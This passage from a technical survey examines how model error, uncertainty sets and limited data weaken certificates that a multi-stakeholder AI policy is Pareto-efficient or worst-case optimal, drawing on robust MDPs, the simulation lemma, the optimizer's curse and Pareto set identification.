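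The results are very different when transition probabilities vary between models, as a small example from the notes shows. There is one stakeholder, and the system chooses between two actions until one of them ends the task. In model 1, action 1 ends the task with a return of 1 and action 2 does nothing. In model 2, action 2 ends the task with a return of 4 and action 1 does nothing. The discount factor is 1/2, so each failed attempt halves the return.

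| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Each action with probability 1/2 at every step | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Action 1, then action 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action 2, then action 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| "1, then 2" with probability 1/3, otherwise "2, then 1" | 0.67 | 3.33 |

The first three policies are stationary. The third policy's return $v$ in model 1 satisfies $v = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 v$, because the system picks the right action half the time and otherwise faces the same problem one step later. The last three are *history-dependent*, meaning their actions can depend on earlier events.

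Among stationary policies, taking action 1 more often raises the return in model 1 and lowers it in model 2. No stationary policy therefore dominates another, and each could be validly certified as efficient among stationary policies. That certificate would still be badly misleading, because each stationary policy is dominated by a history-dependent one. For example, the policy in the last row matches the even randomiser's return in model 1 and exceeds it by 0.67 in model 2.

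The obvious remedy is to compare all history-dependent policies. Their return vectors form a convex set, so every efficient policy still maximises some weighted sum of the returns, although some weights may be zero. In the example, the efficient return vectors lie on the line segment from (0.5, 4) to (1, 2).

For policies that act over time, maximising a weighted sum is NP-hard even for two models with equal weights, and so is finding the policy with the best worst case over two models. The previous section's averaging over models took a few additions for a table of policies, but it is NP-hard here. As with Hladík's theorem, we should therefore expect some true claims of optimality to have no short proof.

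When rewards and transitions are both uncertain and rewards depend on the next state, even calculating the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard with a convex s-rectangular uncertainty set. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

### Worst-case optima that another policy dominates

In the example, no policy earns more than 1 in model 1, so 1 is the highest possible worst-case return. The policy "1, then 2" achieves it, with returns of (1, 2). A policy that tries action 1 twice before switching to action 2 also achieves it, with returns of (1, 1). A proof that this second policy is worst-case optimal would be valid, even though (1, 2) dominates (1, 1). The second policy wastes a step by repeating action 1, because model 2 must be true once action 1 has failed.

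A theorem from the notes, which the previous section mentioned in part, describes the general relationship. For any class of policies whose return vectors form a closed and bounded set:

1. Every worst-case optimal policy is weakly efficient, so no policy does better in every model.
2. At least one worst-case optimal policy is efficient.
3. Some worst-case optimal policies may not be efficient, such as the one that earns (1, 1).
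4. Some efficient policies may not be worst-case optimal, such as "2, then 1", which earns (0.5, 4).

With several stakeholders, we can again treat each pair of stakeholder and model as a separate entry. The theorem then applies to policies that maximise the lowest return any stakeholder gets in any model. R and R2 from the previous section illustrate the third part, since both maximise this lowest return although R dominates R2. The proof of the second part also shows that we can avoid dominated policies by choosing the worst-case optimal policy with the largest sum of returns.

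This extension looks for the lowest return among several people, which makes sense only if their returns are on a common scale. Efficiency alone does not require a common scale. The theorem also guarantees that an efficient worst-case optimum exists, but does not make one easy to find. When transitions differ, finding any worst-case optimum, even an inefficient one, may be NP-hard.

### What a system can learn while it acts

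The policy "1, then 2" does well because a single failure reveals the model. A second example in the notes shows how much this information can be worth over a long run. The system chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability $p$, and action 2 leads there with probability $1-p$. Otherwise the system reaches a bad state, worth 0. From either state, it returns to the start and chooses again.

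Suppose $p$ is either 0 or 1. The best stationary policy chooses its action by coin flip every round and reaches the good state in half the rounds. A better policy flips a coin only in the first round, then repeats that action if it worked and switches permanently if it didn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stationary policy earns 2.37 in either model and the better policy earns 4.29.

Now suppose $p$ could be any number from 0 to 1. This set is convex and s-rectangular, so the theory promises that a stationary policy is worst-case optimal, and the coin flipper is. It earns 2.37 for every $p$, and no policy can guarantee more, because at $p = 1/2$ both actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn. But the policy that looks once has the same guarantee. After the first round, its chance of reaching the good state is

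$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12,$$

with equality only at $p = 1/2$. It earns 3.06 at $p = 0.8$, for example. The coin flipper is therefore dominated across models, even though its worst-case certificate is valid. A solver that relies on rectangularity to search only stationary policies would never find the better policy.

The advantage of looking depends on $p$ staying the same. If $p$ is 1 in the first round and 0 from then on, the policy that looks once always draws the wrong conclusion about later rounds and earns only 0.45, while the coin flipper still earns 2.37. Grand-Clément analyses several adversaries who can change the transition probabilities at every step. If the adversary sees the current state first, only the range of errors in each state matters, not how errors in different states are linked. An s-rectangular set is thus a reasonable description of a world that may change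 from one step to the next, but it can be far too pessimistic for a world that is fixed but unknown.

Suppose a policy is certified, before the system starts, as efficient across models among all history-dependent policies. Then after any sequence of events that can occur, the rest of the policy is still efficient across the models that remain possible. Otherwise, we could replace the rest of the policy after that sequence only, raising someone's return in at least one model and lowering nobody's in any, which contradicts the certificate. So when observations rule out every model but one, the remaining plan is efficient in that model, provided the true model was among those considered.

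A worst-case certificate provides no such protection. The policy that earns (1, 1) remains certified, but after the first failure its remaining plan is worth 2, while switching to action 2 immediately would be worth 4. Certificates that compare only stationary policies have the same problem. One failed attempt provides enough evidence to choose between the actions, but the policy that takes each action half the time continues to randomise.

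*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) covers planning when the model is fixed but unknown and the system also can't fully observe the current state. Its motivating case is a finite list of models from experts who disagree, for example about how to preserve an endangered bird species. The paper points out that such a list is inherently non-rectangular and existing robust methods either don't apply to it or are too cautious.

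Bovy and colleagues treat the identity of the true model as one more hidden part of the state. An adversary chooses the initial probabilities of the models, and the policy then acts on what it observes. They combine linear programming with a standard search method for hidden-state problems, and show that the combination can compute policies for standard benchmarks extended to several environments. They also warn that an expert who uses larger numbers for rewards can bias the result, so the experts must first agree on a scale. Because the method maximises a single worst-case reward, its objective does not rule out a dominated policy like the one that earns (1, 1).

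### Interval MDPs with several objectives

Researchers have studied multiple objectives directly in *interval MDPs*, where each transition probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. In *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) ask whether a single policy can meet a list of targets for all transition probabilities within these bounds.

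In their introductory example, the system acts once. Action $a$ earns a reward of 3 and reaches a goal with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Action $b$ earns 1 and reaches the goal with probability between 2/5 and 3/5. If a guaranteed probability of 1/3 is enough, the system can take $a$ and earn 3. A higher guarantee requires it to take $b$ some of the time. The highest guarantee any policy can give is 2/5, which requires always taking $b$ and earning only 1.

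For larger problems, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose weights for the objectives and find the policy whose weighted sum of returns has the best worst case.
2. Record that policy's returns. If their weighted sum is lower than the weighted sum of the targets, answer "no".
3. If some average of the recorded return vectors meets all the targets, answer "yes" and randomise among the corresponding policies.
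4. Otherwise, choose new weights that favour the targets over everything recorded so far, and repeat.

Each round takes polynomial time, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Hahn and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include everything in NP and co-NP.

This hardness comes from having many goals at once, not from the intervals, because the proof uses ordinary MDPs, treated as interval MDPs whose intervals have zero width. It is compatible with an older, more encouraging result. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) showed that, when the probabilities are known, the efficient frontier can be approximated in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

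The published algorithm also seems not to match the definition of a robust policy, which requires the policy to meet each target under the transition probabilities that are worst for *that* target. The subroutine that calculates the returns instead scores every objective under the transition probabilities that are worst for the weighted sum.

Suppose a system has only one action, which leads to state A with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise to state B. The first stakeholder gets 10 in A and the second gets 11 in B, so their guaranteed returns are 4 and 4.4. With equal weights, the sum of their returns is lowest when A has probability 0.6. The subroutine then records returns of 6 and 4.4, and the algorithm would accept these as targets, although the first stakeholder may get only 4. This mistake is similar to treating T's outcome in model 1, (4, 9), as a guarantee. It can't occur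 if the same transition probabilities are worst for every stakeholder.

The two case studies took a few seconds on a laptop. In one, a robot had to reach a target among obstacles while keeping its route short. The model had 204 states with four actions each, and Hahn and colleagues computed policies for three pairs of bounds:

| Probability of reaching the target | Expected distance | Behaviour |
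|---|---|---|
| At least 0.95 | At most 50 | Takes a long route through open space |
| At least 0.90 | At most 45 | Randomises between the cautious and the risky route |
| At least 0.66 | At most 25 | Goes through a narrow passage |

Simulating each policy 500 times gave results consistent with the bounds. This is some reassurance, but the simulations used the robot's ordinary noise and so didn't test the worst case. That may matter here because a collision ends the trip and so shortens the distance. The transition probabilities that are worst for safety may therefore be good for distance.

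In the other case study, a museum visitor crossing a 14-by-14 grid wanted to leave quickly and avoid closed exhibitions, which carried penalties from 2 to 64. Under the illustrated policy, the visitor mostly ignored the closures with the lowest penalties and walked around the later ones, which had higher penalties. One sample requirement was to leave within 40 steps with a penalty of at most 70.

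*Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (Monir and Soudjani, 2026) uses a target value supplied by the user for each objective instead of computing the frontier. The method looks for a policy and a small region around the targets that is certain to contain the policy's values. The paper's definitions give each objective its own best and worst case, so they don't have the gap described above. Monir and Soudjani demonstrate the method on a recycling robot and an electric vehicle battery.

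The guarantee covers only how close the results are to the targets, and any policy would meet it if the region were large enough. Even a tight region doesn't show that the policy is efficient. If the stakeholders set modest targets, the method may hit them accurately while another policy would have given everyone more.

### Recent work on robust learning with several objectives

The methods described so far assume that someone can write down the uncertainty set. Reinforcement learning is the natural alternative when the environment is too large for that, but multi-objective research has only recently begun to consider changes in the environment. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier multi-objective work focused narrowly on static environments, while research on generalisation assumed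 a single reward.

"Robust" can also refer to changes in the weights on the objectives rather than errors in the world model. *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion* (ICML 2026) uses an adversary that changes these weights from step to step and is penalized for abrupt changes. This is useful for a system whose user may suddenly care more about safety than speed, but it gives no protection if an action has different effects from those the system learned.

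Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Objective Optimization*, address errors in the world model, though for machine learning in general and not specifically for policies that act over time. They evaluate each objective under the probability distribution that is worst for that objective, and they develop gradient methods with provable guarantees. When each objective belongs to a stakeholder, this is the point-based approach and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

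Another option is to maximise one return subject to limits on the others, which is closer to the safety limit of 5 per stakeholder. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) does this mainly for (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty. It does not rely on strong duality, the property that lets many constrained solvers replace limits with penalties.

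Two recent papers present methods that return a set of acceptable actions in each state instead of a single policy. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) allows as many actions as possible while ensuring that every policy limited to those actions meets the specification, whatever the transition probabilities are within their intervals. On all its benchmarks, this left substantially more choices open than standard single-policy methods. A bargaining solver could then pick a policy from this safe set, but the policy would be efficient only within that set.

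*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead limits the loss in each model separately, for every policy that can be built from its recommended actions. It does so because both worst-case and average objectives can favour a policy whose reward is far below the best achievable in some model. If the loss were limited this way for each stakeholder, a policy might still be dominated, but no other policy could give any stakeholder much more, whichever model in the set is true.

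## Bounds on how much model error a certificate tolerates

The methods in the last section require describing every model that might be true. Often people have only one model and a rough idea of how inaccurate it could be. If they prove a certificate in that model, they can still work out what it guarantees in the world.

### Exact efficiency becomes approximate

Write $\hat m$ for the model and $m^*$ for the world. Suppose the modelled return of every available policy is within $e$ of its true return, for every stakeholder:

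$$|v_i(\pi, \hat m) - v_i(\pi, m^*)| \le e \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } i.$$

If $\pi$ is efficient in $\hat m$, then in the world no rival beats it by $2e$ or more for every stakeholder, with a gain above $2e$ for at least one. To see why, suppose a rival $\pi'$ did. Then for every stakeholder

$$v_i(\pi', \hat m) \;\ge\; v_i(\pi', m^*) - e \;\ge\; v_i(\pi, m^*) + e \;\ge\; v_i(\pi, \hat m),$$

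and the middle inequality is strict for at least one of them. So $\pi'$ would dominate $\pi$ in the model, which contradicts the certificate.

A policy certified in the model is still approximately efficient in the world. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) calls an option $\varepsilon$-Pareto optimal if no other option is at least $\varepsilon$ better on every objective. The certified policy is $\varepsilon$-Pareto optimal in the world for every $\varepsilon$ above $2e$.

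The factor of 2 is unavoidable. In *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback*, Bozgan and Tekin (2022) consider two options, where the first is better on every objective by slightly less than $2e$. If the measurements understate the first by $e$ and overstate the second by $e$, the second looks better, and more measurements with the same bias don't change that.

In the four-policy table, P's returns differ by 7 between models 1 and 2, so $e$ is 7. With this value, the result rules out only rivals that beat P by 14 for both stakeholders. S beats P by 5 for both, so the result does not rule it out.

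The bound also limits only gains that everyone shares. Suppose there are just two policies, P with returns of (9, 8) and Z with returns of (20, 8), and the model is correct except that it estimates Z's returns as (20, 7.9). Z dominates P in the world but not in the model, so P gets a certificate, although the first stakeholder could have had 11 more without the second losing anything. The same would have happened with an error of 0.001 instead of 0.1. An arbitrarily small error can therefore lead to certifying a policy that is not Pareto optimal, and the resulting loss to one person can be large.

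A certificate that includes weights gives better protection. Suppose $\pi$ maximises a weighted sum of modelled returns, with positive weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. The weighted sums are also accurate to within $e$, so by the same argument the true weighted sum of $\pi$ is within $2e$ of the best attainable. A rival that dominates $\pi$ in the world can then give stakeholder $i$ at most $2e/\lambda_i$ more. With equal weights and an error of 0.1, the limit is 0.4. But P maximises a weighted sum in the example only if the first stakeholder's weight is at most 1/111, which raises that stakeholder's limit to at least 22. Such a certificate offers little protection to a stakeholder whose weight is close to zero, so anyone who relies on it should check the weights.

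### Margins that protect exact efficiency

A policy stays exactly efficient if it leads every rival by enough for at least one stakeholder. Define its margin in the model as

$$\text{margin}(\pi) = \min_{\pi' \ne \pi} \; \max_i \; \big( v_i(\pi, \hat m) - v_i(\pi', \hat m) \big).$$

If the margin of $\pi$ is above $2e$, $\pi$ is efficient in the world. For each rival, some stakeholder gets over $2e$ more from $\pi$ in the model, and errors of up to $e$ in each of the two values can reduce that lead by at most $2e$. In model 1, P leads R by 1 for both stakeholders, S by 6 for both, and T by 5 for the first. P's margin is the smallest of these leads, 1, so its certificate holds for any error below 0.5.

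This margin is zero whenever policies can be blended, because mixing $\pi$ with a tiny probability of another policy produces a rival with almost the same returns. But a nearly identical rival also has nearly identical errors, so it makes more sense to measure the margin relative to the distance between the two policies. *Optimality conditions in convex multiobjective SIP* (2016) discusses *isolated* efficient solutions, which extend to several objectives a condition used to study the stability of a single optimum. The idea is that any move away from the plan lowers someone's return by at least $c$ per unit of distance. If errors change the returns from such a move by less than $c$ per unit, the move still lowers that person's return. Hladík's plan (6, 6) has a margin of this kind, which helps explain why it stayed efficient for a range of coefficients.

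*Characterization of Highly Robust Solutions in Multi-Objective Programming in Banach Spaces* (2025) adds uncertain linear terms to the objectives and assumes that the set of possible terms is open, meaning that each term could be slightly different in any direction. A plan that is weakly efficient in every such model is then strictly efficient in all of them, because a rival that tied with the plan in one model would beat it on every objective in a nearby one.

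The frontier as a whole is more stable than any policy's place on it. In the example with Z, the modelled frontier contains (9, 8) and (20, 7.9), while the true one contains only (20, 8), so P has dropped out. But if we add to each frontier all the return vectors that are worse than something on it, the two regions differ only by a strip 0.1 high. *Subdifferentials and Stability Analysis of Feasible Set and Pareto Front Mappings* (Cánovas, López and colleagues, 2019) compares frontiers in this way for linear problems whose constraint limits (a budget, for instance) may shift, and calculates how fast the frontier can move. A slightly wrong model may therefore be more reliable for judging which trade-offs are possible than for judging whether a particular policy is efficient.

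### How transition errors accumulate

The standard way to calculate $e$ for Markov decision processes is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024) restate and improve it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Suppose rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, so that with discount factor $\gamma$ values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of the next states, and let $d$ be the largest such total. Fix a policy, with true transition probabilities $P$ and values $V$, and modelled ones $\hat P$ and $\hat V$. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

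$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big) V(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big).$$

The differences in the first sum add up to zero, so we can subtract the midpoint $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from every $V(s')$ without changing the result. What is left of each value is at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size, so the first term is at most $\gamma d / (2(1-\gamma))$. The second term is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest value error in any state. Hence $D \le \gamma d/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma D$, and

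$$D \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, d}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same steps work for history-dependent policies if $D$ is the largest error after any history. They also apply to each stakeholder separately, with the same $d$, because all stakeholders share the transitions. An error of up to $r$ in the rewards adds only $r/(1-\gamma)$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that reward errors are therefore much less serious than transition errors, whose effect grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

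At $\gamma = 0.99$, values range from 0 to 100. If $d = 0.01$, the lemma allows an error of 49.5. The certificate then guarantees only that no rival improves every stakeholder's value by more than twice that error, or 99 points, so it rules out almost nothing.

Part of the problem is the recursion, which lets the model misplace a fresh $d/2$ of the probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and modelled distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-d/2)^t$, and with known rewards this gives

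$$D \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d/2)}.$$

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the system stays forever in a state worth 1, but the model has it move to a state worth 0 with probability $d/2$ at each step. The model's error then equals the bound. With $d = 0.01$, the probability of moving is half a percent per step, and the model underestimates the total value by a third.

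| Transition error $d$ | Value error, simulation lemma | Value error, tight bound | Twice the tight bound | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 | 9.4 | 20 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.495 | 0.493 | 0.99 | 2 billion |

### The data this requires

The last column assumes that someone estimates the probabilities by trying an action $n$ times in a state and counting where it leads. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, quote the standard bound, due to Weissman and coauthors. With $k$ possible next states, the total absolute error is below

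$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln\big((2^k - 2)/\delta\big)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten next states and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 9.9, so $n$ must be about $19.85/d^2$. Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as much data.

These figures cover one state-action pair. To be 95% confident about 1,000 pairs at once, we can allow each a failure probability of 0.00005. That raises the requirement at $d = 0.01$ to about 340,000 samples per pair, or 340 million in total.

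A better inequality can't remove the dependence on the number of next states. Qian and colleagues argued that a published bound without this dependence is probably wrong, because the typical error grows with the square root of the number of next states when they are equally likely. Their formula implies that with ten equally likely next states, even an *average* error of 0.01 requires about 57,000 samples.

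### Why the bounds are usually too pessimistic

The $2e$ result assumes that the model may understate a rival while it overstates the certified policy. Often the two errors have the same source and the same sign. Suppose model 1 ignores a 50% chance that the project is cancelled on the first day and nobody gets anything. Every return in the table is then twice what it should be. The largest error is 4.5, so the bound would allow a rival that is 9 better for both stakeholders. But halving all the returns changes no comparison, so P and T are still efficient.

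Only errors in the differences between policies matter. If every policy's modelled lead over every other is accurate to within $e'$ for each stakeholder, the earlier proof works with $e'$ in place of $2e$. In the cancelled project, the largest such error is 3.5, in T's lead over S for the second stakeholder.

Simulation optimization chooses designs by running a simulator fitted to data. *Input–Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation* shows that when an input error affects two systems in the same direction, comparing them is easier than estimating either one precisely. In *Simulation Optimization Under Input Uncertainty*, He and Song illustrate the point with a queue whose owner must choose a capacity between 5 and 11 customers. The best capacity depends on the arrival rate and the mean service time, and it is 6 at their true values of 1.1 and 1.4. Some other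 estimates also lead to 6, so they give the right decision even if their profit forecasts are wrong.

The lemma also weights every state equally, even though an error in a rarely visited state has little effect. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of ever reaching a state, and the model is right until then, even a completely wrong model of what follows changes the policy's value by at most 0.1 out of 100. A second version of the simulation lemma in the reinforcement learning survey weights errors by how often the data-collecting policy visits each state, then adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the data-collecting policy.

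That second term matters a great deal for efficiency because a certificate compares a policy with all its rivals, and some of them may go directly to the state that the certified policy almost never visits. Ignoring rarely visited states is reasonable when predicting how one policy will perform, but much less so when claiming that no other policy is better.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from a fixed set of past episodes. Finding one good policy requires accurate values only for near-optimal policies. They prove that, for any method that fits a transition model, accurate values for all policies at once can require more data than this by a factor equal to the number of states.

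The results for many tasks are encouraging for bargains. If we treat each choice of stakeholder weights as a task, finding a near-best policy for each of $K$ weightings chosen in advance increases the data requirement only by a factor of about $\log K$. Preparing for any reward function, including those of stakeholders who haven't yet come forward, again increases the data requirement by a factor of the number of states.

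### The optimizer's curse

The bounds so far treat overstatement and understatement alike, but optimization favours policies that the model overstates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if each option's estimated value is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is still too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the truly best option, with true values $v$ and estimates $\hat v$. Then

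$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is truly best, and the second because $a$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages at least zero.

If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. The effect shrinks when the options differ in quality. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average overstatement is 0.54. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which their 2007 correction fixed. Shared errors also shrink the effect, since an error that raises all the estimates equally doesn't affect which option is chosen.

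The same bias affects a whole frontier. Suppose ten policies all truly return (5, 5), and the model's errors are independent for each policy and stakeholder, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, 2.9 of the ten appear efficient. The modelled returns of these policies average 5.67 for each stakeholder, and the highest modelled return for either stakeholder averages 6.54. The bias per stakeholder is smaller than for a single objective because a high modelled return for one stakeholder can be enough to put a policy on the frontier. Still, a bargaining solver would be choosing among a range of seemingly attractive compromises when every policy actually has the same outcome. If the safety limit were 5.5 per stakeholder, some policies would probably appear to meet it, although none does.

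*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) links the bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does better on the data used to fit it than on new data. *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) proposes a way to measure it for several objectives. It combines the performance of all the selected solutions into one number, first as the optimizer expected it from the training data and then as measured on unseen data, and takes the difference. (Field evidence of overstated frontiers comes later, with the case studies.)

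A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of value. The choice itself need not be bad, and in the example with ten equal policies, all choices are equally good. But the choice can suffer when the model is more accurate for some policies than for others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving less weight to noisier estimates. Suppose we expect policies to return about 5 to each stakeholder, with a standard deviation of 2. The model estimates returns of (10, 10) for a familiar policy, with a standard error of 1, and (12, 12) for an exotic one, with a standard error of 5. The adjusted returns are (9, 9) for the familiar policy and about (6, 6) for the exotic one, so the familiar policy now dominates the exotic one instead of being dominated by it.

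Ben-Haim objects that this remedy requires someone to supply the prior probabilities. For an unprecedented policy, there may be no record of similar policies to base them on, and the model's errors are also likely to be largest for such policies.

### Identifying efficient policies from samples

One can try the options repeatedly and infer from the results which are efficient, instead of bounding a model's error. Statisticians call this *Pareto set identification*. Each trial gives a noisy return vector, or part of one. The aim is usually to identify the efficient options correctly with a stated probability, such as 95%, in as few trials as possible.

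Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, apply the idea to public arenas where people compare the answers of two language models. They look for the language models that no other beats on every objective, such as code, maths and writing. (In the terms used here, these are the weakly efficient ones.) Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compare each remaining candidate with randomly drawn opponents on each objective, and record its average win rates.
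2. Calculate a *gap* for each candidate, which measures how clear its status is.
3. If the largest gap is well above the statistical uncertainty, classify that candidate as efficient or not, set it aside, and recalculate the gaps of the others.
4. When no gap is large enough, collect more comparisons and repeat.

For an inefficient option, the gap is the largest amount by which some other option beats it on every objective. For an efficient one, it is the smallest separation needed to confirm its status or to classify another option relative to it. Applied to the returns in model 1, this definition gives a gap of 6 for S and 1 for P, R and T. The number of samples an option needs grows with the inverse square of its gap, so R needs about 36 times as many as S. The small leads that leave a certificate vulnerable to model error therefore also take many samples to confirm. If a gap is zero,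 the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to finish.

Shan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. With $K$ candidates, $k$ objectives and gaps of at least $\Delta$, the number of comparisons needed grows as $kK/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For 35 candidates, five objectives and a gap of 0.1 (which corresponds to winning 52.5% of comparisons), their lower bound implies that, on the hardest problems, no method with a 95% guarantee has a 95% chance of finishing in under about 40,000 comparisons.

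*Bandit Pareto Set Identification* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2023) gives algorithms for a fixed number of trials, whose probability of error falls exponentially as that number grows. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) gives a method for finding efficient options among those that meet known limits, such as a minimum return on each objective. This method needs far fewer samples than first finding the options that meet the limits and then comparing them. The method in *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* gives an approximate answer. It discards an option only if some rival's lower confidence bounds exceed the option's upper bounds by a set tolerance on every objective. If the confidence intervals are correct, it never discards an efficient option, and with enough data it removes every option that some rival beats by a clear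 margin on all objectives.

For policies that act over many steps, it is usually more economical to sample transitions than to try each policy separately. The data yield an interval for each transition probability, and the result is an interval MDP that contains the true one with a stated probability. (These intervals form a rectangular uncertainty set.)

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most earlier implementations misused confidence intervals. They collected data, calculated 95% intervals and, if the final bounds were too wide, collected more data and calculated 95% intervals again without correcting for the repeated checks. But a standard interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, and someone who keeps checking will eventually find one that misses the true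 value. Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences*, which stay valid however often they are checked, and their tool still needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) had already cut sample requirements by up to a factor of 100 by estimating the probabilities better. Such savings make the billions in the earlier table less forbidding, but they don't change the inverse-square law.

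### Which world the samples come from

All these guarantees assume that the data come from the world in which the policy will be used. Samples from a simulator identify the policies that are efficient in that simulator. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (He and Song, 2025) stresses that errors in a simulator's inputs persist even with infinite simulation, and it therefore splits one budget between real data and computing time. Shan and colleagues' algorithm recovered the right frontier in every trial on three arena datasets, but the same logged comparisons defined that frontier and supplied the algorithm's samples. The tests therefore provide no evidence about next year's users, who may ask different questions.

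Bozgan and Tekin study data in which some observations have been replaced by arbitrary values. A single extreme value can move an average arbitrarily far, so their algorithm uses medians. If 10% of the observations, picked at random, are replaced and returns are normally distributed, the median can still be off by about 0.14 standard deviations. By the factor-of-2 argument, no amount of such data can reliably distinguish an efficient option from one that is up to 0.28 standard deviations worse on every objective.

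A policy can also change the world the data came from. He and Song contrast an ambulance service, whose choice of standby location doesn't affect where emergencies occur, with a seller, whose new price changes the next period's sales. An AI system acting on behalf of a whole society would be more like the seller.

Collecting the right data can be dangerous as well. The method of Kueffner and colleagues deliberately explores unsafe states and assumes that the system can be reset afterwards. It also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or at least a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. Without this knowledge, no finite run of safe outcomes can rule out a catastrophe, because its probability per step might be too small for it to have happened yet. Yin and Wang's bounds use records of past behaviour instead of new experiments, but those records must include visits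 to every state that some policy could reach.

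## Axioms for stakeholders who believe different models

The methods so far treat doubt about the model as shared among stakeholders, but often each stakeholder is confident in a different model. Each then judges a policy by what it would give them under their own model, so whether a policy is efficient depends on who believes what. A solver that needs one utility for each stakeholder and policy, such as davidad's, has to take those utilities from somebody's model.

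The table shows what each stakeholder expects to receive from the four original policies.

| Policy | Stakeholder 1 believes model 1, stakeholder 2 believes model 2 | Beliefs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 1) | (2, 8) |
| R | (8, 5) | (6, 7) |
| S | (3, 6) | (7, 2) |
| T | (4, 4) | (9, 9) |

In the middle column, R dominates T, although T is efficient in both models. R is now efficient, even though in each model some policy dominates it. With the beliefs swapped, T dominates every other policy because both stakeholders expect 9 from it, but one of them will get 4 whichever model is true.

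### A policy that settles bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what efficiency by the parties' own beliefs demands of an AI system that acts over time. The motivating case is two nations deciding whether to share one powerful system or build competing ones. Each party has its own utility function $U_j$ and its own probabilities for how the world responds to the system's actions. A policy counts as Pareto optimal if no other policy gives both parties a higher expected utility, with each expectation taken under that party's own probabilities. (This is weak efficiency.)

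If the system can pick at random among policies before it starts, every such policy maximises a weighted sum $w_1 \mathbb E_1[U_1] + w_2 \mathbb E_2[U_2]$ for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. Critch's proof rests on reading this sum as the expected utility in a single imaginary world. A coin toss at the start, with probabilities $w_1$ and $w_2$, decides whether party 1's model is true and party 1's utility counts, or party 2's model is true and party 2's utility counts. The best policy for that world updates its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule. After actions $a$ and observations $o$, it therefore takes the next action that maximises

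$$\sum_j \; w_j \; \mathbb P_j(o \mid a) \; \mathbb E_j[\,U_j \mid o, a, \text{next action}\,].$$

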